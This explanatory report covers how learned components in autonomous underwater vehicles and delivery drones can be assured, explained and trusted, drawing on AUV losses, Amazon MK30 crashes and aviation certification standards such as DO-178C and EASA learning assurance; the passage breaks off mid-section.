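# Assurance, Explanation and Trust in Autonomous Underwater and Aerial Vehicles

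## What do assurance, explanation and trust mean for these vehicles?

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an uncrewed, untethered submersible that carries out a mission without continuous human control. Companies, navies and research institutes use AUVs to map the seabed and inspect pipelines and cables. An uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft with no pilot on board, and a growing number of drones make some of their own flight decisions. Both kinds of vehicle now carry learned components, which are parts of the software, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers have decades of practice in showing that hand-written software meets its specification. Much of that practice fails for a network, because nobody can write a full specification of what a damaged pipe looks like. It is therefore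 an open question what evidence could justify relying on such a vehicle. Assurance is the work of producing that evidence and the argument that connects it to a stated property, such as safety. An explanation is an account of why the vehicle did what it did. Trust is an attitude people hold towards the vehicle, with or without evidence.

The discussion below uses two examples. One is an AUV that follows a pipeline along the seabed and reports damage, using a learned detector on its sonar and camera images. The other is a drone that delivers parcels to houses and uses a learned detector to avoid obstacles and choose where to land or drop the parcel.

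### The software of the two vehicles

*Advancing Accessible Underwater Robotics* (Hamoda, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes, part by part, the Mini-Girona, a real vehicle similar to the one in the pipeline example. It costs about $50,000 and took part in RAMI 2025, a student competition in a marina at La Spezia, where vehicles had to follow a pipe, report damage markers and turn a valve. It is only loosely an AUV, because it communicates through a tether and the team turned the valve by remote control. It has two cameras, a rotating sonar, a compass, a pressure sensor and a Doppler velocity log, which measures speed over the seabed from the echoes of sound pulses. The learned components are in perception, the step that identifies objects from raw readings. A network from the YOLO family of object detectors outlines pipes, valves and damage markers in the camera images, and LLaVA, a model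 that takes images and answers in text, reads numbers and colours from the cropped regions.

After that, the vehicle relies on equations. For navigation, an extended Kalman filter estimates the vehicle's position by predicting it from the last known velocity and correcting the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to the more reliable sensors. The planner grows branching random paths until one connects the vehicle to its goal without touching a mapped obstacle, and it replans when a new obstacle appears. A proportional controller then sets speeds according to the remaining distance. The underlying control architecture allows for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, but the steering that Hamoda and colleagues describe is conventional. Fault handling consists of replanning, a magnetic emergency switch and the people at the other end of the tether.

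Some underwater robots steer without learned models. In *Low-Cost Underwater In-Pipe Centering and Inspection Using a Minimal-Sensing Robot*, Jakkala and O'Kane (2026) steered a vehicle through a flooded pipe 46 cm wide with two sonars, a geometric formula for the centre of the pipe and a simple feedback controller. The formula works because the radius of the pipe is known in advance. No comparable formula exists for corrosion, so detectors are learned even on vehicles whose steering is not. But according to *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026), underwater planning is shifting towards deep reinforcement learning and predictive control, and some vehicles now use learned models to find their position from the shape of the seabed.

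The boundary between learned and hand-written software has moved further in aerial vehicles, at least in research. Dharmadhikari, Khedekar and colleagues (2026), in *The Unified Autonomy Stack*, released software that they flew in a mine, a forest and the cargo hold of a ship. Detection is learned, as is one layer of steering, which uses depth readings directly to avoid nearby obstacles. The position estimate, path planner, autopilot and a last-resort filter are hand-written. The filter alters any command that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. These layers overlap deliberately, because a planner that relies on a single map will steer into whatever the map has missed. Dharmadhikari and colleagues mention thin obstacles as a typical case. More ordinary designs, such as *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), only add a learned detector to a conventional autopilot.

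Choosing a drop zone shows how the learned and hand-written parts mesh. Ghazanfari and Wei (2026), in *See&Say*, use one network to estimate depth from a single camera, and a hand-written test marks as unsafe any ground where depth changes too steeply. A second network marks objects from a list of hazards, and a vision-language model extends the list to suit the scene. The program then lays a grid of circles over the image and computes for each circle c

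safe(c) = 1 − (unsafe pixels in c ÷ all pixels in c).

A circle qualifies if the result reaches a threshold, such as 0.95, so it can pass with a twentieth of its area marked as hazardous. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but there is limited evidence that the pixels are labelled correctly. With five frames of context, the method judged the main drop pad correctly 97.5% of the time, but the dataset had only 120 frames, from three suburban scenes in Fairfax, Virginia.

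The prototype in *Optimizing Delivery Logistics* (2025) has an even simpler rule, under which the drone climbs five metres when its detector reports an obstacle. An engineer could verify that rule in an afternoon but would learn almost nothing about whether the drone clears obstacles, because that depends on the detector.

### Verification, validation and the rest of the vocabulary

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) defines verification and validation together as the process of gaining confidence that a system is correct relative to its requirements. Engineers commonly distinguish verification, which is checking whether the product meets its requirements, from validation, which is checking whether those requirements describe what the job needs.

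In one comparison, Ghazanfari and Wei gave a detector the ten object categories of a standard aerial dataset, from pedestrians to buses, and used it to mark unsafe ground. On average, 99.7% of the pixels it marked were unsafe, but it found only 8.1% of the unsafe pixels. The detector would easily pass verification against a requirement that every flagged object be a real hazard, yet the drone would still treat most unsafe ground as safe for dropping parcels, because back yards contain many hazards outside those ten categories.

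Assurance is wider than both. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, describe it as understanding and mitigating the risks of operating autonomous systems, and stress that an assurance argument holds only in its intended context. An accident in Tolleson, Arizona, shows why the context matters. On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones flew into the same mobile crane minutes apart. According to the timeline reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), ground crews scanned the area for obstructions at 06:58 and found none. A construction crew raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00. The first drone hit it at 09:49, before the day's second scan, normally done around midday. The drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet above the ground, as planned.

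The factual report gives no probable cause. Amazon's spokesman was confident that there "wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association took two strikes on one obstacle as a sign of a systemic problem. These positions are closer than they sound. If the drones behaved as designed, the operation's design assumed that a morning scan of the air would stay accurate until noon, and assurance has to cover that assumption as much as the aircraft.

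Such assumptions belong in the operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system or component is designed to work. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned part inside it. The pipeline vehicle shows why this distinction matters. The Mini-Girona can dive to 50 metres, but the competition basin was 4 to 6 metres deep, with visibility of 1 to 3 metres. A detector trained only on images from that basin would have a far narrower domain than the vehicle, which could carry the detector out of its domain without any part breaking. For parcel drones, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, regard the main difficulty as specifying what the drone should do in situations beyond the limits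 of its training.

A safety case collects all this into one structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For the pipeline AUV, the top claim might be that the vehicle will not strike the pipe while inspecting it at a stated distance and speed in water of a stated clarity. The supporting evidence might include simulator runs, pool trials and harbour missions, each with a reason why it is relevant to the claim. Hamoda and colleagues tested their vehicle in a simulator, then a pool, then the marina, though they did so to prepare for a contest rather than to build a safety case.

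Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a product meets its requirements. It differs from permission to operate. The Tolleson cargo flights, for example, were lawful under an exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which released the operator from a rule without confirming that the product satisfied it. Certification has so far relied on developers deriving software from requirements and testing it against them. Werner judges that framework unsuitable for components learned from data. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, instead asks for evidence that an AI-based system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain.

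### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of the vehicle. Chance and colleagues treat it as the result of an objective assessment against appropriate standards, and distinguish it from users' trust, which has its own causes. Abeywickrama and colleagues add that people gain and lose trust over time, and that a system must be safe and be seen as safe before anyone will rely on it. Even a flawless pipeline detector is of no use to the pipeline's owner if no engineer believes it. A detector that seems plausible but has a poor record is worse, because people will use it.

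When trust exceeds trustworthiness, people over-rely on the system. In March 2026, for example, the NTSB found that over-reliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes of cars running Ford's BlueCruise driving system. Over-reliance on an AUV would be harder to notice. An analyst who has checked thirty correct reports from the AUV may sign the next one without opening the images.

Disuse is the opposite error, in which a person overrides or shelves a system that is right. It is harder to document because no one investigates when an operator ignores good advice and nothing happens. False alarms are a likely cause. In another of Ghazanfari and Wei's comparisons, a detector instructed to look for flat ground marked more than half of the safe ground as unsafe. A remote supervisor who had watched it repeatedly reject clear lawns would soon ignore its warnings, including the correct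 ones. Operators need appropriate reliance, which means following the vehicle when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and no general level of confidence, high or low, will produce that.

Many of the people the drone puts at risk also never decide to rely on it. On 20 November 2026 an MK30 delivered shampoo to a back yard in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. As it climbed away, it struck a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on the garage next door, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The customer had expected a truck and the garage's owner had ordered nothing, so neither could calibrate their trust in the drone. People in their situation depend on whoever judged it trustworthy on their behalf.

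### Explanations for different people

*Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that the FAA has opened an investigation into that crash, and the cause is not yet established. The crash is still a convenient case for asking what would count as an explanation, because the answer depends on who asks.

A remote operator with a few seconds to act would want a short statement of what is happening now, such as "there is a wire overhead and the drone is holding its position." Some research systems already produce such text. For example, software by Dharmadhikari and colleagues uses a vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions about the scene, with a confidence score and a brief reason. An engineer has days and wants to find a cause she can fix. She would ask whether the training images contained thin cables against foliage, and whether the detector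 registered the cable but the planner discarded it. FLYING reported that an MK30 had clipped an internet cable during lift-off in Waco, Texas, a year earlier, so she would also want to know whether the two events had the same cause.

Investigators need a record that they can test against rival accounts. Two MK30 drones crashed in December 2024 after incorrect altitude readings, during tests of a software upgrade in Oregon. Bloomberg reported that rain had interfered with the sensors. That explanation made the crashes understandable, but the NTSB's final report, as summarised by FLYING, found that there had been no rain in the area that day. A vehicle's fluent account of its own behaviour can also be plausible but false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the behaviour. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European pilots' association,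 the ECA, wants something close to the record investigators need, with the workings of aviation AI open to scrutiny and accessible after a failure.

A certifier must assess every flight that the approval would allow. She needs to know how thin a wire the drone can detect, at what range and in what light, and what the drone does when it detects nothing. An explanation of a single decision can reveal a relevant flaw, but it cannot answer these questions for all the flights she must assess.

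### What there is to lose

An unproven component can harm people, cause the loss of the vehicle, or return wrong data from a completed mission without anyone noticing. Which of these a failure causes depends less on the network than on what surrounds it.

At a competition in La Spezia, heat on the first day disrupted the Mini-Girona's communication with its sonar and one of its control boards, which impaired autonomous navigation and data collection for two days. Nobody was hurt and the team kept its vehicle. If the fault had left it on the bottom, the loss would have been about $50,000, or $400,000 for the larger Girona 500 on which it is modelled. The team also knew at once that something was wrong, whereas a detector that misses a crack gives no sign of failure. The vehicle surfaces on time with a full set of images and a report that the pipe is intact, and the owner postpones the repair.

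The usual meaning of "safety-critical", that a failure can injure or kill, does not fit the AUV well. When nobody is aboard or nearby, a missed detection loses money and knowledge. It becomes a safety matter when a diver is working on the same structure, or when someone later and elsewhere relies on the inspection to decide that a gas line is fit for use. In the second case, the vehicle may have worked without fault, and the hazard lies in the data it collected.

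There is no such delay above a street. If the same kind of network misses the same proportion of objects there, the aircraft can hit a wall. Ryan, in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*, described debris falling beside a block of flats in Richardson in February 2026. At Tolleson, a battery caught fire on the ground. The reports from Tolleson, Waco and Huntington Woods all record no injuries, but this is only partly reassuring because Amazon says it operates nearly 6,000 flights a day. At that rate, a failure that occurs once in a million flights would occur about twice a year.

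Aviation therefore uses design assurance levels to set the rigour of development by the worst credible effect of a failure, and an aircraft with nobody aboard is not exempt if it flies over people. The difference also affects what each vehicle should give up when something goes wrong. The MK30 can break off a flight and scan the ground for a clear place to land, and if the only clear place is a pond, a sound design accepts the loss of the drone. A pipeline AUV in trouble should usually abandon the survey to save the vehicle, provided that it reports to its owner which stretch of pipe it did not inspect.

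## What is different about operating under water and in the air?

Seawater absorbs radio waves, so a submerged AUV cannot radio its owner that it skipped a stretch of pipe. It has to send the message as sound or wait until it surfaces. It also cannot receive satellite positioning, and people on the ship can supervise little of what it does. A drone has a fast link and usually satellite positioning, but it may have only a few seconds to use them.

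### A slow link to the surface

Radio travels farther under water at lower frequencies. In seawater, a 1 MHz signal loses about 63% of its field strength every 25 cm, and a 10 kHz signal loses the same share every 2.5 m. Published ranges therefore vary. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025), which describes a working fleet of small AUVs, gives a few centimetres for Wi-Fi and radio, while *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026) allows tens of metres for radio and light. Both ranges are too short to reach a ship kilometres away.

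Sound travels much further but carries little data, and it carries less as the range increases. According to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), acoustic modems working below 10 kHz can reach tens or even hundreds of kilometres at tens to hundreds of bits per second. Between 10 and 100 kHz, the rate rises to kilobits per second and the range falls to a few kilometres. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* gives a typical rate of 1 to 10 kbit/s and reports that a link of several kilometres can need tens of watts of transmission power. An AUV draws that power from the same battery that drives its propeller.

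If the pipeline vehicle is 3 km from its ship, a query takes two seconds to arrive and the reply takes another two, because sound travels at about 1,500 m per second in water. An operator can tolerate that delay, but the low data rate is a bigger problem. At 5 kbit/s, a one-megabyte image (8 million bits) takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, to send. A vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s covers 2.4 km in that time. Small vehicles may have far lower data rates. The AUVs in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* exchange 30 bytes every four seconds, or 60 bit/s, and at that rate the image would take 37 hours.

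Thirty bytes can hold a time, a position, a depth, a damage category and a confidence score. The operator therefore receives the detector's conclusion without the image behind it, and cannot check it independently during the dive. A safety case that listed the operator's approval as a separate safeguard would count the detector twice. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) mentions limited bandwidth as one difficulty of keeping people involved in underwater operations.

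The link is also unreliable. Sound reflects off the surface and the seabed, and the delayed echoes interfere with the direct signal. Messages from different vehicles can collide, so in the small fleet one lead vehicle starts every exchange. The human operator has a fixed acoustic beacon and, for now, can send only one type of command, which aborts the mission.

Several seconds without contact suggest a fault on a drone, and designers can make the gap trigger a landing. Long gaps are normal for an AUV, however, so people on the ship may be unable to tell a vehicle in trouble from one that is working well. Its safety therefore cannot depend on someone noticing a problem and stepping in.

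### Position, visibility and training data

Satellite positioning uses radio, so an AUV can take a fix only at the surface. Once submerged, it usually estimates its position by dead reckoning, which means adding up its measured speed and heading over time, so small errors accumulate. If the error grows by 0.1% to 1% of the distance travelled, the vehicle will be 20 to 200 m from its estimated position after 20 km. A constant heading error of just under 0.6 degrees is enough to cause a 200 m error over that distance.

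Configuration mistakes can cause larger errors than the sensors do. Griffiths and Trembanis list the faults of Autosub3, a British research vehicle, during 2005 and 2006 in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*. On one 32 km mission, after the satellite antenna had flooded on an earlier dive, the vehicle finished 700 m north and 250 m east of its expected end point, an error of 2.3% of the distance. On another mission, the team had configured an upward-looking Doppler sensor as a downward-looking one, so the vehicle took the sea surface as its reference and its navigation was out by a factor of 1.5. These records are old, but a better sensor would not have prevented the second error. Assurance has to cover the settings that the crew enters as well as the sensors' specified accuracy.

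Following a pipe limits the vehicle's sideways position error but not its error along the pipe. If the vehicle reports a crack with an uncertainty of 200 m either way, the repair crew has 400 m of pipe to search. The vehicle could correct its position estimate by recognising a valve whose position is on the chart. The learned detector would then be part of the navigation system, and misidentifying a valve would shift the location of every defect reported afterwards.

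Cloudy water makes such mistakes more likely. Light from the vehicle's lamp has to reach the pipe and come back. If the water removes 63% of the light in each metre, about 14% remains after the round trip to a pipe 1 m away, and 0.25% remains if the pipe is 3 m away. Particles near the lens also scatter lamplight back into the camera. Poor visibility can leave even a slow vehicle little time to react. In the murky La Spezia basin, a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s would reach an object first seen 2 m ahead in 1.3 seconds.

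Sonar works at longer range than cameras but produces false images. An echo that bounces off the seabed on its way back can appear as an object that does not exist, and a smooth, angled surface can reflect the sound away and be missing from the image. A tide or the vehicle's own thrusters can stir up silt in minutes, so the vehicle needs a way to measure whether its detector is still within its operational design domain.

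The air can also be dusty. According to FLYING, Amazon said it paused its commercial drone service in January 2025 over concerns that dust was interfering with the drones' altitude sensors. The company discovered the problem only after flying in the Arizona desert.

Training data are also hard to collect under water, because damage is rare and ship time is expensive. If one image in 10,000 shows a defect, a developer who wants 1,000 examples needs 10 million images, or 116 days of continuous filming at one image per second. Someone then has to confirm the defects, perhaps by sending a diver. Developers can photograph streets far more cheaply, but crane booms and loose cables rarely appear in ordinary street photographs, so drone developers also lack examples of the objects that matter most.

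### Speed, weight and people below

The MK30 cruises at up to 73 mph, according to FLYING, or about 33 m/s. It would travel 130 m during the four seconds that a query to the AUV takes. It also cannot simply stop, because in forward flight its wings hold it up and they need moving air. The MK30 can change to vertical flight on its six propellers, but that takes time, and a purely fixed-wing aircraft has no such option. It has to turn. The radius of a level turn is

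r = v² ÷ (g tan φ),

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 33 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 190 m.

Avoiding an obstacle takes less room than a full turn. Moving 20 m sideways at the same bank angle takes at least 2.7 seconds, during which the aircraft flies nearly 90 m. Another second to detect the obstacle and choose a response brings the total to about 120 m, not counting the distance flown while rolling into the turn. The certifier can therefore ask for evidence that the detector finds obstacles reliably at 120 m or more.

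Some obstacles will probably be too thin for a camera to detect from a distance. A cable 1 cm thick, seen from 120 m by a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 90-degree field of view, covers about a fifth of a pixel. More training will do little to help a detector find an object that faint, so the vehicle has to rely on maps, another kind of sensor or a slower approach to avoid cables.

A drone can carry only a light computer for this work. The MK30 carries parcels of up to 5 pounds (2.3 kg), and an extra half-kilogram of processor and battery would use up more than a fifth of that. The power an aircraft needs to hover rises roughly as its weight to the power of 1.5, so a 10% heavier drone needs about 15% more. Developers therefore have good reason to shrink a network before installing it. If they tested only the full-sized version, they tested a different component from the one that flies.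 Buoyancy supports an AUV's weight, but its processor and thrusters still share a battery that may have to last all day.

Drones can also lose satellite positioning, because the signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a nearby transmitter can drown them out. The drone then has to use the same kind of estimate as the AUV. At the edge of the MK30's service area, about 7.5 miles (12 km) from base, an error of 1% would be 120 m, enough to deliver the parcel to the wrong address. False satellite signals are worse than missing ones, because the drone may not detect them.

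When any part of an aircraft fails in flight, the aircraft comes down on whatever is below it. The MK30 has a certified maximum weight of 82 pounds (37 kg), according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a test crash in Oregon. If it fell from 200 feet without air resistance, it would hit the ground after 3.5 seconds at 35 m/s, with about as much energy as a small car moving at 24 km/h.

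### Where each vehicle can retreat

A fallback state is the condition a vehicle enters when it cannot safely continue its mission. An AUV usually surfaces, often by dropping a weight so that it floats up. Griffiths and Trembanis regard open water as fairly benign because the vehicle can rise to the surface or sink to the seabed and send its position from either. Near the coast, it may surface beneath a ship or among divers and fishing gear, and under ice it cannot reach the surface.

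Griffiths and Trembanis illustrate the difference with a software fault. In 1999, seven hours into a mission in the North Sea, Autosub1 became stuck in an oval path 125 m long and 75 m wide, at the correct depth. The ship's crew easily found it using its acoustic pinger. One expert then estimated the probability that this fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle in four environments: 0.001 in open water, 0.003 near the coast, 0.1 under sea ice and 0.7 under an ice shelf. In open water, the vehicle would be lost only if its locating beacons or emergency release also failed. The exact values are one person's judgement and should not be relied on. Still, the estimated risk rose 700-fold from open water to an ice shelf with the same vehicle and fault, so a safety case written for the North Sea provides almost no evidence that the vehicle would be safe in Antarctica.

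Surfacing can fail even without ice. The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* describes a trial in which an altimeter fault sent Autosub2 ploughing through soft sediment. Mud packed its nose and left it too heavy to rise, even after it dropped its weight. The National Oceanography Centre also reports that a faulty navigation sensor later sent Autosub3 the wrong way. It hit the bed of the Celtic Sea and was caught in a discarded fishing net for several weeks. Rescue equipment can also disable a vehicle. On two missions in 2006, the line of Autosub3's recovery float came loose and jammed the vehicle's propulsion.

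Returning to the start requires good navigation and a route that is still open. In August 2004, Autosub2 was returning from a 144 km mission off Greenland when it met a deep ridge of ice that had drifted across its planned path, as Pebody (2008) reports in *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration*. The crane at Tolleson was also an unexpected obstacle. A vehicle can also stop and wait, as the Canadian AUV Theseus did in 1996 when it parked under the Arctic ice after failing to home on a beacon (Marine Technology Magazine, 2016). Waiting gives the crew time, but it helps only if they can find the vehicle before its battery runs out.

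Hovering also gives a drone more time, but only minutes, because it uses a lot of power. It requires working propellers and a correct altitude. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle instead, but the turn described above requires a clear space almost 400 m across. Flying home requires battery reserve and an open route. Landing ends the flight soonest but shifts the danger to anyone on the ground.

The MK30's emergency landing, which Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, worked after the drone clipped the cable in Waco. But the drone relies on its onboard perception system to find a clear spot, so this fallback is least reliable when that system fails.

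Amazon's own testing exposed another weakness in February 2025, when the company tried this landing procedure at Pendleton, Oregon, with a cart deliberately placed in the delivery area. While the MK30 hovered there, an employee flew another drone above it. The MK30 detected the drone and descended, struck the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned vertical ascent, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was a failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle, and the operator reported no mechanical fault before the accident. It is unclear from the record whether a learned component missed the cart or downstream software chose a poor response. In either case, the MK30 could have passed a test that included only the cart or only the second drone.

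### Two vehicles lost under Antarctic ice

Autosub2 disappeared on 16 February 2005 beneath 250 m of ice, about 15 km from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf. According to the National Oceanography Centre, its beacon gave the team a precise location, but they had no way of reaching it. In *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006), the board of inquiry attributed the loss to a technical failure but could not identify the cause without the vehicle. It judged an abort command and a loss of power to be equally likely causes.

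The first possibility is worrying because an abort is supposed to save the vehicle. Griffiths and Trembanis record several aborts on Autosub3 that followed failures of its internal data network. These aborts happened in open water, where surfacing was harmless, but under an ice shelf the same response would strand the vehicle against the ice.

The board estimated a 52% probability that the fault originated in manufacturing or assembly, 25% in maintenance and 14% in design. These estimates came from a group of experts who had to agree on a single answer, a method that Griffiths and Trembanis warn is open to group-think. Strutt also reports that the designers had no formal procedure for assessing technical risk, which the board considered a major management weakness. None of these findings implicates a learned component, and the practical advice concerned electrical connectors and wiring.

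Ran, a seven-metre AUV belonging to the University of Gothenburg, disappeared in early 2024. The university dates the loss to January in *Ran*, while the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research project the vehicle was serving, dates it to the first weekend of February. The team had programmed Ran's route in advance and had no continuous contact with it under the ice. They had increased the risk gradually, starting near the seabed outside the ice and moving closer to the underside of the ice on later dives. Ran completed several successful missions that season, but failed to appear at its meeting point after a long dive under the Dotson Ice Shelf. Searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing.

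In the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, project leader Anna Wåhlin said, "All we know is that something unexpected happened under the ice." Neither the university nor the project mentions a learned component, but without the wreck nobody can say which part failed. If an AUV vanished because its detector missed a wall of ice, its images and logs would be lost too, and the developers would not know what to correct. The evidence about such a vehicle may therefore come only from its successful dives.

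### The MK30 crashes

Drone investigators usually have the wreckage and often the flight data. The two MK30s that crashed during the December 2024 tests, also at Pendleton, cut power to all six propellers while still airborne, one at 217 feet above the ground and the other at 183 feet four minutes later. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which draws on NTSB documents, reports that the software shut down the motors because faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, indicated that the drones had landed. The MK30 also lacked a backup sensor that the previous model had carried. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, followed by a loss of engine power.

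Shutting down the motors is the right action on the ground but disastrous at 217 feet. Similarly, an underwater vehicle in the North Sea can respond to a fault by dropping a weight to surface, but doing so under an ice shelf may lose the vehicle. Evidence that such a response works is of little use without evidence that it starts only where it is appropriate.

A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025) attributes the Pendleton crashes to "an AI malfunction". The NTSB's finding does not support that description if "AI" means a learned component, because a hand-written rule that stops the motors below a certain lidar reading could fail in the same way. Labelling every crash of an autonomous aircraft an AI failure would make accident records useless for judging how often learned components are at fault.

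The Tolleson collisions are harder to classify. Weather does not explain them, since the NTSB Reports archive records daylight, calm wind and visibility of 10 miles. The first drone flew east for 55 seconds before its data stopped about 150 feet short of the crane. An avoiding turn would have taken only a few seconds, which left ample time if something on board could detect the crane. The NTSB's factual account does not describe the perception system, so it is unclear whether a learned detector missed the boom or the drone was relying on the morning's ground scan during cruise.

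The second collision raises a different problem because this drone took off after data from the first had stopped, at 09:49:03. According to NTSB Reports, it left the delivery centre at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes later, and hit the same crane at about 09:58. It dropped from 200 feet to 60 in its last four seconds of data. FLYING notes that this descent may have come before or after the impact, but the drone was heading east and its last position was 160 feet east of the crane, so it had probably already struck the boom and was falling.

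The factual account does not establish what Amazon's staff knew during those seven minutes. An AUV crew might reasonably have blamed such a silence on a bad acoustic link, but a drone operator has little reason to suspect the link. A rule grounding every other flight when one aircraft stops transmitting would probably have saved the second drone without a better detector.

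## How do aviation authorities propose to approve learned components?

Aviation authorities had a method for approving software long before aircraft used neural networks. For example, a programmer writes the rule that stops a drone's motors after landing to meet a stated requirement, and an inspector can trace that requirement to the code and then to a test. Authorities in Europe and the United States want to keep as much of this method as they can and replace the parts that fail for a neural network, but neither has finished this work.

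### Failure rates and design assurance levels

The examination starts with a functional hazard assessment of the aircraft, in which engineers list the ways each function could fail and grade the worst credible effect of each failure. That grade determines the highest acceptable rate for that failure and the design assurance level (DAL) of the software and electronics that implement the function. The scale for large aeroplanes is as follows.

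| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
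| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | No requirement |

The rates apply to failures of a whole function, such as braking. Engineers can estimate them for pumps and sensors, which wear out at measurable rates. But a software fault recurs whenever its trigger does, as when the two MK30s at Pendleton shut down their motors within four minutes of each other. Aviation therefore assigns no failure rate to code and uses the level to set how much work the developer must do. A level A program has satisfied more objectives than a level C program, but nobody has measured whether it fails less than once in a billion hours.

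Smaller aircraft get easier targets. US guidance for the lightest single-engined piston aeroplanes accepts one catastrophic failure per million hours, with level C software.

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, lists 71 objectives for airborne software at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Most concern a chain of documents. The developer derives high-level software requirements from the system requirements, breaks them into low-level requirements that a programmer can code directly, and records the links in both directions.

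For the drop-zone program in the first example, a high-level requirement might be that the drone accepts a circle only if at least 95% of its pixels are safe. One low-level requirement would define how to count the pixels, and another would define the comparison with the 95% threshold. The comparison would become a single line of code, which a tester would try at 94%, 95% and 96%. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that engineers must examine abnormal conditions, such as invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, so the tester would also try an empty image.

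After the requirements-based tests have run, a tool reports any code that none of them exercised. This step, called structural coverage analysis, is meant to find behaviour that no requirement calls for. If it finds a line that accepts any circle when the battery is low, either someone forgot to write the requirement or the line should not be there.

### A network that passes with two tests

A very small network is enough to defeat this check. Suppose that it judges a landing spot from two measurements between 0 and 1, the steepness of the ground, a, and the contrast in brightness across it, b. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

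h₁ = max(0, 2a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = 1 − h₁ − 2h₂

The drone lands if y is greater than zero.

A gently sloping lawn, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, gives both neurons the value 0.1, so y is 0.7 and the drone lands. That one test executes every line of the program, which satisfies the coverage requirement for level C. A steep, uniform bank, with a = 1 and b = 0, gives y = −1, and the drone stays up. Together, the two tests cover both outcomes of the program's only decision, as level B requires. Because that decision contains a single condition, they also meet the coverage requirement for level A.

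Suppose training had produced +2 in the last equation instead of −2. The lawn scores 1.1 and the bank still scores −1, so both tests pass and coverage is still complete. The drone then reaches a garden pond, which is perfectly flat and full of bright reflections, with a = 0 and b = 0.9. The original network scores the pond −0.8 and rejects it, but the altered network scores it 2.8, well above the lawn, so the drone lands in the water.

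DO-178C derives tests from requirements, so a requirement to avoid water would have led to a pond test. But the developer would need a similar requirement for every kind of ground that could fool the network, and coverage analysis, which is meant to reveal missing requirements, gives 100% with or without them. Researchers have proposed counting the neurons that the tests activate instead of the lines of code they execute, but that would not help here because the lawn activates both neurons.

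Traceability is also a problem. With seven numbers, an engineer can work out that h₂ penalises contrast without slope, and that this term keeps the drone out of the pond. This is much harder for a real detector, which has millions of numbers and runs much the same few loops of code over all of them. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing a new standard for machine learning, identifies this as the gap in current certification, because the machine develops the low-level design and nobody can trace that design directly to the function's purpose.

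### Learning assurance for the landing detector

EASA proposes to examine how the developer produced the learned component. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency's early reasoning that assurance should shift to the data and the learning process, and that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on operational data that was not used in training. EASA called this approach learning assurance and developed the process with Daedalean, a Zurich company that builds vision systems for aircraft. EASA described the result as a W-shaped assurance cycle.

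The shape extends the V that engineers draw for ordinary development, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. Learning assurance adds a second descent and ascent. The developer goes from data to a trained model on the first descent, verifies the model on the first ascent, puts it on the aircraft's computer on the second descent, and carries out the final checks on the second ascent. For the delivery drone's landing detector, the work would go roughly as follows.

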